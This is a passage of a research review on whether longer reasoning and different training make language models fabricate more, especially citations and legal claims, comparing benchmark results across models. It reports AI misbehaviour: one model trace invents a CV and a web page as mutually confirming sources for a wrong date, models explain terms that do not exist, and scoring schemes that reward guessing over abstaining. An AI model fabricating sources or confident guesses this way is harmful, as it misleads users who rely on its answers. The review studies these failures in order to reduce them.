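| 0 (independent) | 1.7 | 1.3 to 8.1 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.4 to 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | −0.5 to 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | −1.8 to 11.2 |

The range includes zero if the correlation is above about 0.07, and a correlation that high is quite likely among claims about the same legal problem. However, if both runs used the same 100 opening questions, hard questions would have raised both rates, and the difference would be less noisy than the table shows. On balance, the rise is weak evidence that medium effort is worse than low.

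GPT-5.2 clearly benefits from some reasoning on legal questions. Even with a correlation of 0.2 between claims, the 17.6-point drop from no reasoning to low effort has a margin of error of only about 7 points either way. The 3.1-point drop from low to high effort is within the range of chance even if the claims are independent, so the benefit of going beyond low effort could be several points or nothing.

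Errors by the judge could also hide some of the benefit of reasoning. A human annotator who reviewed 100 of the judge's legal decisions agreed with it in 86% of cases on whether a source supported a claim. If the judge wrongly failed 14% of good claims and wrongly passed 14% of bad ones at every effort level, measured differences would be only 72% as large as the real ones. The real gain from the first step of reasoning would then be about 24 points instead of 17.6. The judge may also treat long, detailed claims more harshly than short ones, which would count against the higher settings.

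Effort reportedly made a much larger difference for GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, whose error rate fell from 16.7% at low effort to 4.3% at max on prompts chosen because they tend to induce errors. That would be a drop of about three quarters, compared with about a tenth for GPT-5.2's legal rate between low and high. Max is a higher setting than any Fan and colleagues tried, which could explain some of the contrast. Extra reasoning may also help most on prompts that provoke errors, for instance because they contain a false premise that a model can spot, whereas a request for the holding of an obscure case gives it much less to spot.

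### Lower rates and longer answers

A hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, but a reader may care more about the number of false statements in an answer. From low to high effort, Opus 4.5's rate fell only slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%, while the number of checked claims rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Failed claims therefore rose from about 547 to 651, or from 5.5 to 6.5 per conversation, and supported claims rose from about 637 to 803.

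Whether this is an improvement depends on how the answer is used. Failed claims made up about 39% of the net increase in claims, so the additional material was no worse than the rest. At high effort, a lawyer who checks every citation gets more usable authorities, but one who files the answer unchecked gets an extra false statement in each conversation.

From no reasoning to high reasoning, GPT-5.2's failed claims fell from about 588 to 380, while its supported claims rose from about 679 to 1,097. This rules out the simplest explanation for its lower failure rate, that the model says less when it reasons and so has less to get wrong.

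Answers probably lengthened more than these counts show, because the benchmark checks at most five claims per answer. At high effort, both models were within 4% of the resulting maximum of 1,500. Suppose an answer contains eight claims at low effort and twelve at high effort, and 45% fail in both cases. A reader then sees 5.4 false claims instead of 3.6, but the benchmark samples five claims each time and records about 2.25 failures in both. The number of distinct references, which gives some sense of the growth, rose by 46% for Opus between low and high effort and by 42% for GPT-5.2 between none and high. If a model's failure rate stays level as its answers lengthen, high effort probably adds more false statements than the table implies.

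### How reasoning helps a model recall

Reasoning helps with a mathematical proof because each step depends on the one before. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why it also helps with recalling a single fact, such as the year of a court decision, which has no steps. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, without access to search. One set was SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected part of SimpleQA, and the other was EntityQuestions, which fills simple templates with names.

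The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers was right, a measure called pass@k. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and at k = 100 it indicates whether the model can produce the fact at all. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at high k, and in some cases nearly doubled it. So besides making likely answers more likely, reasoning brought out facts that the models had stored but almost never produced without it.

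Breaking a question into parts does not explain the gain from reasoning. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that the complex ones benefited more. That comparison is imprecise because there were few complex questions, but the researchers identified two other causes by experiment.

One reason reasoning helps is the extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it reads or writes, so writing more before it answers lets it do more. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from running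 the model in its reasoning mode. With its normal reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so the meaningless text produced most of the improvement on a single attempt.

On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as the filler grew to about 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models process), then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The filler also never fully matched real reasoning. Extra length alone therefore does not reliably improve recall, which is compatible with the uneven results from higher effort on HalluHard.

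The other cause is that recalling facts during reasoning makes related facts easier to recall. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed any facts that revealed the answer from those recalled in the reasoning and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It answered correctly. When they instead gave it meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, lists of facts clearly outperformed such filler.

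A model citing a paper might benefit in the same way. It may be more likely to recall the finding correctly if it first recalls who wrote the paper, what data they used and which earlier work they were responding to. But Gekhman and colleagues tested only short answers, and a paper's detailed findings may be missing from the model's memory.

That limitation matters for interpreting HalluHard. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examined facts that models had stored and found that reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. The two studies agree, though they share some authors and so aren't fully independent. HalluHard's gains on research questions were only about 4 points, even though these findings suggest that reasoning should help most with obscure papers.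 The most likely reason is that the models had never stored most of the details those questions call for. The judge's strict scoring may also hide some improvement.

As with Li's test, better recall doesn't necessarily mean less fabrication. A high pass@100 means the right answer appears at least once in 100 attempts, but a user normally sees only one. In the tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no correct answer to about 72% of SimpleQA-Verified questions on a single attempt, even with ordinary reasoning.

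### False facts in the reasoning

The model produces the facts it reasons from, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from 100 reasoning traces per question and had a model with web search check each one. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

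Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the researchers also compared pieces of reasoning about the same question. The difference in accuracy was much smaller but remained. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy with true ones and got slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where equal accuracy on every question would give 1. Much of the raw gap probably reflects difficulty, but false intermediate facts also seem to lower accuracy themselves.

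In work with citations, reasoning can carry an error forward as well as correct it. If a model wrongly writes early in its reasoning that a court reversed a decision, it may then choose sources that fit the reversal. The final answer may contain several failed claims that all stem from a mistake the user never saw.

Gekhman and colleagues also estimated that keeping only reasoning that recalled specific facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and that requiring all those facts to be true would raise it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy would rise from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. These gains are modest, and verifying the facts required a checker with web access, which a model working from memory lacks.

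### Noticing doubt and dropping weak claims

Reasoning could also reduce fabrication by helping a model notice that it doesn't know something and abstain. Fan and colleagues found in a short test of obscure and fictitious items that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning on, especially when the item was real but little known.

DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend in the same test, and some other studies have found that reasoning makes models less willing to abstain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from "effective" thinking, which makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. That could be right, but it explains little unless researchers can identify effective thinking by something other than its results. If they call reasoning effective whenever fabrication falls, then effective reasoning reduces fabrication by definition.

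In a larger test, *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) found that reasoning models often did no better than smaller general-purpose ones at abstaining when asked about things that do not exist. They generated 62,411 plausible names for such things, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real names. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, so any information a model gives about one of the remaining names is invented. They tested 23 models on all or part of the set.

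Their results do show where reasoning could help. Six widely used models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented thing existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The models could often recognize an invented name, but didn't do so when the question assumed it was real. A request such as "cite a case holding that..." also assumes that the case exists. A model could use its reasoning to check that first, which is the easier question. Reasoning models did poorly on the benchmark, which suggests that many do not do this consistently.

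There is less direct evidence that reasoning leads models to drop weak claims. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2's legal answers contained more checked claims and fewer failed ones. The model may have replaced doubtful citations with ones it recalled more firmly, or reasoning may have improved its recall of the same citations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the claims in the model's reasoning with those in its final answer.

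### Differences between companies

On HalluHard, hallucination rates often differ more between makers than between one model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes. DeepSeek-Reasoner, Kimi-K2-thinking and GLM-4.7 (77.1%), from the Chinese company Z.ai, all reasoned before answering but had higher average rates than GPT-5 with reasoning off.

Later models appear to follow the same pattern. GLM-5.2 reportedly scored 74.8% on HalluHard at maximum effort without search, compared with 46.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Thinking. If so, GLM-5.2 improved on GLM-4.7 by only 2.3 points and still fabricated more than GPT-5 had with no reasoning. The two companies' models differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't show why their scores differ, but it is evidence against the view that long reasoning alone keeps fabrication low.

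## The view that reasoning increases fabrication

In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which gives OpenAI's own test results, reports that both models made more false statements than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
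| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's explanation for o3's result was that the model makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more false ones. The figures support this. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. O3's share of correct answers was 12 points higher than o1's and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher, as one would expect if o3 attempted questions that were too uncertain for o1 to answer. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to its small size.

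All three models reason before answering, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that a newer reasoning model can fabricate more than an older one. The increase didn't last, since gpt-5-thinking's share of incorrect claims on ChatGPT traffic was about a third of o3's. Other developers saw the opposite result even in early 2025. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA after its reasoning training. This disagreement led researchers to compare models with and without such training.

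### Models with and without reasoning training

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared twelve models with and without large-scale training of this kind. Some of their reasoning models were distilled, meaning they had learned by imitating R1's written reasoning.

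The comparison used three tests. TruthfulQA contains questions likely to elicit common falsehoods, HalluQA tests truthfulness in Chinese, and HaluEval tests whether a model can identify which of two answers is factually correct. The table gives the share of truthful or correct answers for three of the pairs and for two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested separately.

| Without → with reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
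|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so the poor DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama results don't hold for every reasoning model. The HaluEval scores for R1 and the distilled models are also suspiciously low. Guessing would score about 50%, and R1 was barely above that while the distilled models were far below it. Ignorance alone would not put a model that far below chance. The distilled models may have run out of space or given their choice in the wrong format, or they may have consistently preferred the invented answer. The drops therefore probably overstate how much factual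 knowledge the models lost in training.

To find the causes, Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 answered wrongly. Most of R1's errors came from a wrong intermediate step. The next most common problem was a final answer that contradicted sound reasoning. In some other cases, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. The sample contains only questions on which R1 did worse, so it can't be used to measure how often reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

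Li and Ng blame the reward. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and the model has a probability p of being correct. Most attempts at a hard question then teach the model nothing, and a rare success produces a large change. The variance of these training updates, relative to the square of their average, is

(1 − p) / p

This value is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts, so training on questions the model rarely gets right is very unstable. The model must also keep varying its answers to find one that earns a reward, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a signal to change. The reward also gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. These arguments explain why the training is a poor way to teach facts, but they don't establish that the finished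 model must fabricate more, because they would also apply to hard mathematics, where the same training works.

Their remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. An automated checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with a passage that contains the relevant facts. It scores the sentence 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The total reward for an answer with N sentences of reasoning is

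R = R_answer + (1/N) × (sum of the sentence scores)

A correct answer whose reasoning has two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted would earn 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, while a wrong answer with the same reasoning would earn 0.25. The method also adjusts the training signal sentence by sentence, so it penalizes a false step even when the final answer is correct.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its responses were about as long as those of a model trained on final answers alone, but had more factual steps. These results are good evidence that reasoning training need not increase fabrication, and that length was not the main problem. Checking each sentence against a passage resembles checking a citation, although Li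 and Ng tested the method only on short questions and mathematics.

### The order of training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that whether reasoning makes a model hallucinate more depends on how the model learned to reason. Some developers first train the model on worked examples of reasoning (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning, while others use only one of the two. The researchers gave models from each group 4,326 questions from SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA, an easier trivia collection, without access to sources. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two comparisons from each group.

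| Training | Without → with reasoning | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Examples, then reinforcement | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
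| Examples only | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Examples only | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. Models with only one stage mostly did worse, and every one of them lost accuracy on average across the two tests. This helps explain Li and Ng's results, since most of their weakest reasoning models were distilled and had learned only from examples.

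This view doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 did better than V3 in one study and worse in the other. The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA ask a model to recall a fact, while TruthfulQA and HaluEval present it with a tempting falsehood. Reasoning may help R1 recall facts but also help it justify falsehoods. Work with citations involves both tasks, because a model has to recall what a paper found and resist a user's mistaken account of it.

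The link between training order and accuracy may not be causal. The models with both stages include companies' leading products, which probably also received more data and more careful training in other respects. The models with only one stage are mostly research models or cheaper variants. Yao and colleagues did not train any of the models themselves, and they acknowledge that a firm conclusion would require training models under controlled conditions.

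They also measured accuracy, not fabrication. A reasoning model that gets stuck in a loop and never answers loses accuracy without stating anything false. On SimpleQA, 17.8% of the wrong answers from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement, repeated the same flawed line of thought. Another 4.6% had a final answer that didn't match the reasoning. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. These behaviors are more common with one-stage training, but more than three quarters of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed neither.

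The study's confidence results may matter more for citations. The researchers asked each model the same question ten times and measured its confidence by how often the answers agreed. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, that answer should be right about 90% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 with GLM's two-stage training, but grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 for Qwen3-14B, which learned from examples only. A model with a wide gap may keep giving the same invented reference, so asking it again would not expose the error.

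Yao and colleagues also argue that one-stage training erases a model's internal record of its own uncertainty. They trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. But nine of the classifier's ten reported accuracy figures equal the models' TriviaQA scores, the accuracy it would get by always predicting "right", so it is doubtful that the classifier measured uncertainty.

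### More reasoning in the same model

Training studies change the model, so they can't show what happens when a user raises the effort setting. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested this directly by varying the amount of reasoning in 14 models without search access. The test used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 that resemble ordinary search queries and 824 that require combining several facts. Most of the models had instructions to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

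More reasoning rarely improved accuracy by much. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed. Wrong answers often became more common. As a share of all SimpleQA questions, they rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They fell by 4.4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a distilled version of R1.

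Most of the increases and decreases in errors came from changes in how often the models answered, which did not require them to know more. When Grok-3 mini avoided an error on SimpleQA by reasoning longer, it declined to answer in 93.1% of cases and found the right answer in the rest. Of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made with longer reasoning, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at low effort.

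Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 60 and it still gets only 20 right, its wrong answers double from 20 to 40 even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

Zhao and colleagues support this with a mathematical limit. Take a fact that no general knowledge could help a model work out, such as a stranger's birthday. A model without search can draw only on what training left in its parameters, so no amount of reasoning can give it more information about the answer than the parameters contain. If there are m equally likely answers and the parameters hold I bits of information about the right one, the chance of error is at least

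1 − (I + 1) / log₂(m)

For a birthday with 365 possibilities and no stored information, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 88%, while the true chance of a wrong guess is 99.7%. With 4 bits of stored information, the minimum falls to 41%. The limit still allows reasoning to help when a model has stored a fact but struggles to retrieve it, which is what Gekhman and colleagues observed. It doesn't determine whether the model will guess or decline to answer, so it isn't enough to predict a rise in fabrication without the experiments.

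Another experiment, with GPT-5 mini, supports the distinction. On 200 hard research questions, more reasoning with a search tool raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, when the model had no new information to reason about, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

Some of the measured harm from longer reasoning also arises because the lowest settings cut reasoning short. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes used up its 256-token budget before reaching an answer, and then declined to give one. With 512 tokens it could finish, and it confidently gave the wrong amount for a defendant's bail bond. The lower error rate at 256 tokens came partly from these interruptions, so it is not a good reason to prefer less reasoning.

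### How a doubtful guess becomes an answer

One pair of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces illustrates the process. The question is when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of the AI society AAAI. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, the model considers 2011, 2012 and 2014, leans toward 2012 but marks it as uncertain, and then abstains.

At high effort, the model starts with 2008 and then considers 2004. It states that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which is false and rules out the correct year, and then suggests "maybe in 2005". A few lines later, it presents this guess as a memory of reading a sentence that names Mylopoulos as a 2005 fellow. It then imagines a CV with the entry "Fellow of AAAI (2005)" and a list on the society's website that includes the name.

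The model had no access to a CV or a website. It made up the contents of both from the same guess, then treated them as separate sources that confirmed each other. It wrote several times that it must be sure, but each check only repeated the guess. It then answered 2005.

This case is especially relevant to citations because the model invented supporting documents as well as a date. If the user had asked for a source, the model might have cited the imaginary CV or web page. The experiment did not test this, since the question was only about the year.

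Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in other wrong answers from this model. At low effort, the final wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning on average, compared with 17.2% at high effort. But the reasoning was over eight times longer at high effort, so the wrong answer appeared later in absolute terms. The model then spent most of its remaining reasoning returning to that answer, often with invented details.

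### Reasoning that overturns a correct answer

In the Mylopoulos example, reasoning replaced an honest refusal, but it can also replace a correct answer. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen3 models the same TriviaQA questions with reasoning off and on, and counted how many answers changed.

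| Qwen3 size | Right with reasoning off (%) | Corrected by reasoning (%) | Spoiled by reasoning (%) | Right with reasoning on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 31.6 |
| 4B | 39.8 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| 8B | 52.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 56.4 |
| 14B | 59.1 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 62.8 |
| 32B | 61.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 65.1 |

Reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled at every model size, so this is evidence that reasoning does some harm but helps overall. The net gain fell from 6.9 points in the smallest model to about 4 in the largest. Reasoning also spoiled a smaller share of correct answers in larger models, overturning about 22% of the smallest model's but only about 10% of the largest model's.

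Some of these reversals could be random, because a model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice in the same mode. But the reasoning in these cases often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", which suggests that reasoning led the models to abandon some correct answers. Wang and colleagues propose that reasoning increases doubt about a half-remembered fact and brings in related names and details, one of which then replaces the correct answer.

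Reconsidering an answer is useful in mathematics because the model can check each step against the problem. When a model reconsiders who wrote a paper, it can check the name only against its own memory. If its first answer was correct, reconsidering may only produce the name of a co-author or someone with a similar name.

Their remedy, MARGO, changes the answers compared during training. The usual method samples several reasoned answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so poor reasoning can be reinforced if the other attempts are worse. MARGO adds to the group answers that the same model gives without reasoning, so that reasoning is reinforced only if it improves on answering directly.

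Suppose four direct answers to a question are all correct, but only two of four reasoned answers are. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, ignoring a small bonus for correct formatting. The reasoned answers alone average 0, so the correct ones are 1 above the average and the wrong ones 1 below. Including the direct answers raises the average to 0.5. The correct reasoned answers are then 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 1.5 below, so training on balance discourages reasoning on this question. If the reasoned answers had done better than the direct ones, including the direct answers would have favored reasoning.

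Wang and colleagues report that MARGO improved factual reliability in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B across six sets of questions and preserved their mathematical ability. The result supports their explanation, since training aimed at harmful reasoning reduced errors without removing reasoning. However, both models are small, and the training requires a known correct answer to each question, which is rarely available when the task calls for a long, cited answer.

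### Questions about things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen asked models what invented technical terms meant, and their results allow model types to be compared separately from effort settings. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b gave an explanation 54.8% of the time, and a distilled 32-billion-parameter version of R1 did so 67.0% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, did so only 10.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B, which is also not a reasoning model, had the highest rate of all, at 87.3%. The models also differ in training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

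More reasoning reduced fabrication in the same model. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b's rate fell from 54.8% to 41.0% for the meaning of invented terms, and from 55.0% to 30.5% for their dates of origin. These figures include only completed answers, and at medium effort the model often reached its length limit before finishing. If it tended to reach the limit on terms for which it would otherwise have fabricated an answer, excluding them would make medium effort look better than it was.

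The fall is still striking, because gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers rose by 25 points in the SimpleQA experiment. The two tests differ in ways that could reverse the effect. SimpleQA asks about real people and events, so a longer search of memory turns up related material that can support a guess. An invented name has no such material, and a longer search may make that clearer. In SimpleQA, the model was also told to decline when unsure, so at lower effort it declined many questions that it could answer wrongly at higher effort. Cited conversations are probably closer to SimpleQA when the user asks about an obscure real paper, and closer to the invented-name test when the user has misremembered a title.

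### Questions about supplied evidence

Models can also make errors that don't involve recall. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chess games, records of computer sessions and small artificial worlds. The researchers knew the full state of each one, so software could check every answer, but the models often saw only part of that state. In the artificial worlds, a model might have to read a description of a room and predict which tiles a flood will cover in a few steps.

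There, GPT-5.5's overall error rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 7.2% to 8.1% at the maximum budget. Sonnet's error rate rose more on questions about cause and effect, from 19.7% without reasoning to 25.0% at low, 24.0% at medium, 25.9% at high and 27.1% at maximum. About 5 points of that 7.4-point increase came from turning reasoning on. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events in place of those it could have read or worked out.

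In the other settings, error rates were lower with reasoning. In chess, reasoning halved Sonnet 4.6's error rate, from 39.7% to 19.8%, and cut GPT-5.5's from 48.3% to 0.3%. On the computer records, Sonnet's error rate fell steadily from 20.8% without reasoning to 13.8% at maximum reasoning. Liu and colleagues caution that comparing models with and without reasoning on the computer records overstates the benefit, because models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for their whole answer, while reasoning models had 16,384.

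GPT-5.5 seemed worse at recognizing unanswerable questions about the computer records when it reasoned at low or medium effort than when it did not reason. Its accuracy on these questions was 80.8% without reasoning, 76.9% at medium effort, and 84.3% at high effort. There were only slightly more than 100 such questions, so the drop at medium effort amounts to about four answers.

These results apply mainly to citation tasks where the model has already found its sources and has to describe them correctly. The computer records are the closest match because they are long, messy documents in which later lines can contradict earlier ones. Reasoning mostly helped with those records. Predicting floods in a toy world is less like reporting what a paper found.

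### Wrong answers per question and per claim

Whether reasoning looks harmful can depend on how researchers calculate the error rate. Zhao and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions, including those the model declined to answer. The hallucination rate for citation-heavy tasks includes only the claims a model makes. Its closest equivalent for short questions is wrong answers divided by answers given, which can be calculated from the published figures. The table shows both measures for a separate SimpleQA test, in which Zhao and colleagues ran models with reasoning off and on.

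| Model | Wrong, as a share of all questions (off → on) | Wrong, as a share of answers given (off → on) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 54.9 → 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.4 → 40.6 | 84.6 → 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1 → 48.1 | 69.8 → 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 62.0 → 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 → 30.0 | 95.3 → 90.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 → 33.1 | 92.4 → 90.7 |

With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions at about the same level of reliability. It therefore gave wrong answers to a much larger share of all questions, although the share of its answers that were wrong fell slightly. On questions that combine several facts, the share of answers that were wrong fell for all six models with reasoning on. GPT-5's share fell from 41.6% to 19.2%. Its wrong answers rose from 10.4% to 15.4% of all questions, but its correct answers rose much more, from 14.6% to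 64.9%.

The first count matters more to someone who relies on answers without checking them, and the second to someone who checks every citation.

A request for citations also pushes a model to answer from the start, so longer reasoning probably has fewer refusals to turn into answers. Longer reasoning could instead lead the model to make more claims within an answer. Claude Opus 4.5's legal answers in HalluHard fit this pattern. They had more failed claims per conversation at high effort than at low effort, while the hallucination rate barely changed.

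## The view that training incentives matter more than size or reasoning

Many of the results so far depended less on what a model knew than on whether it guessed when it didn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers train models to guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Developers then tune their models to do well on these tests. If this is the main cause of fabrication, a larger model or longer reasoning will reduce it only to the extent that it makes the model guess less.

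Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the four, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Under the usual marking, answering scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so answering gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero. On 100 questions where p is 10%, guessing scores about 10 points and produces about 90 false statements.

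Now suppose the test deducts k points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)k

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A test designer who wants models to answer only above some confidence t can set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure of its answer gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points by answering under the first penalty, and loses an average of 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 points under the second. It should therefore answer on the first test and decline on the second, although its knowledge is the same on both.

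Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. They want this change made in the popular tests, because they doubt that a few more hallucination tests would do much while the others keep rewarding guesses. They examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields). Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its guidelines suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

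The arithmetic is correct, and the survey shows what the tests reward. Neither proves that companies' training rewards the same thing, since a company could tune its model on other measures. But the reinforcement learning that Li and Ng analyzed does use this marking scheme, giving credit only for a correct final answer. Direct evidence requires comparing models before and after such training.

### Facts that appear once

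Incentives explain only why a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues trace the missing knowledge to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can learn only the birthdays it reads. Einstein's appears in many documents, while an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

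The facts that appear exactly once give an estimate of how much is missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a large share of the birthdays in a collection turn up only once, many other birthdays probably didn't make it into the collection. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays will still produce dates for those people. The paper proves that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate after pretraining is at least

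s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

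For birthdays, m is 364. If 20% of a billion training examples state a birthday that appears nowhere else, and δ is zero, the model must get at least 20 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 19% wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 percentage points, which makes the bound negative, so it is useful only for very large collections.

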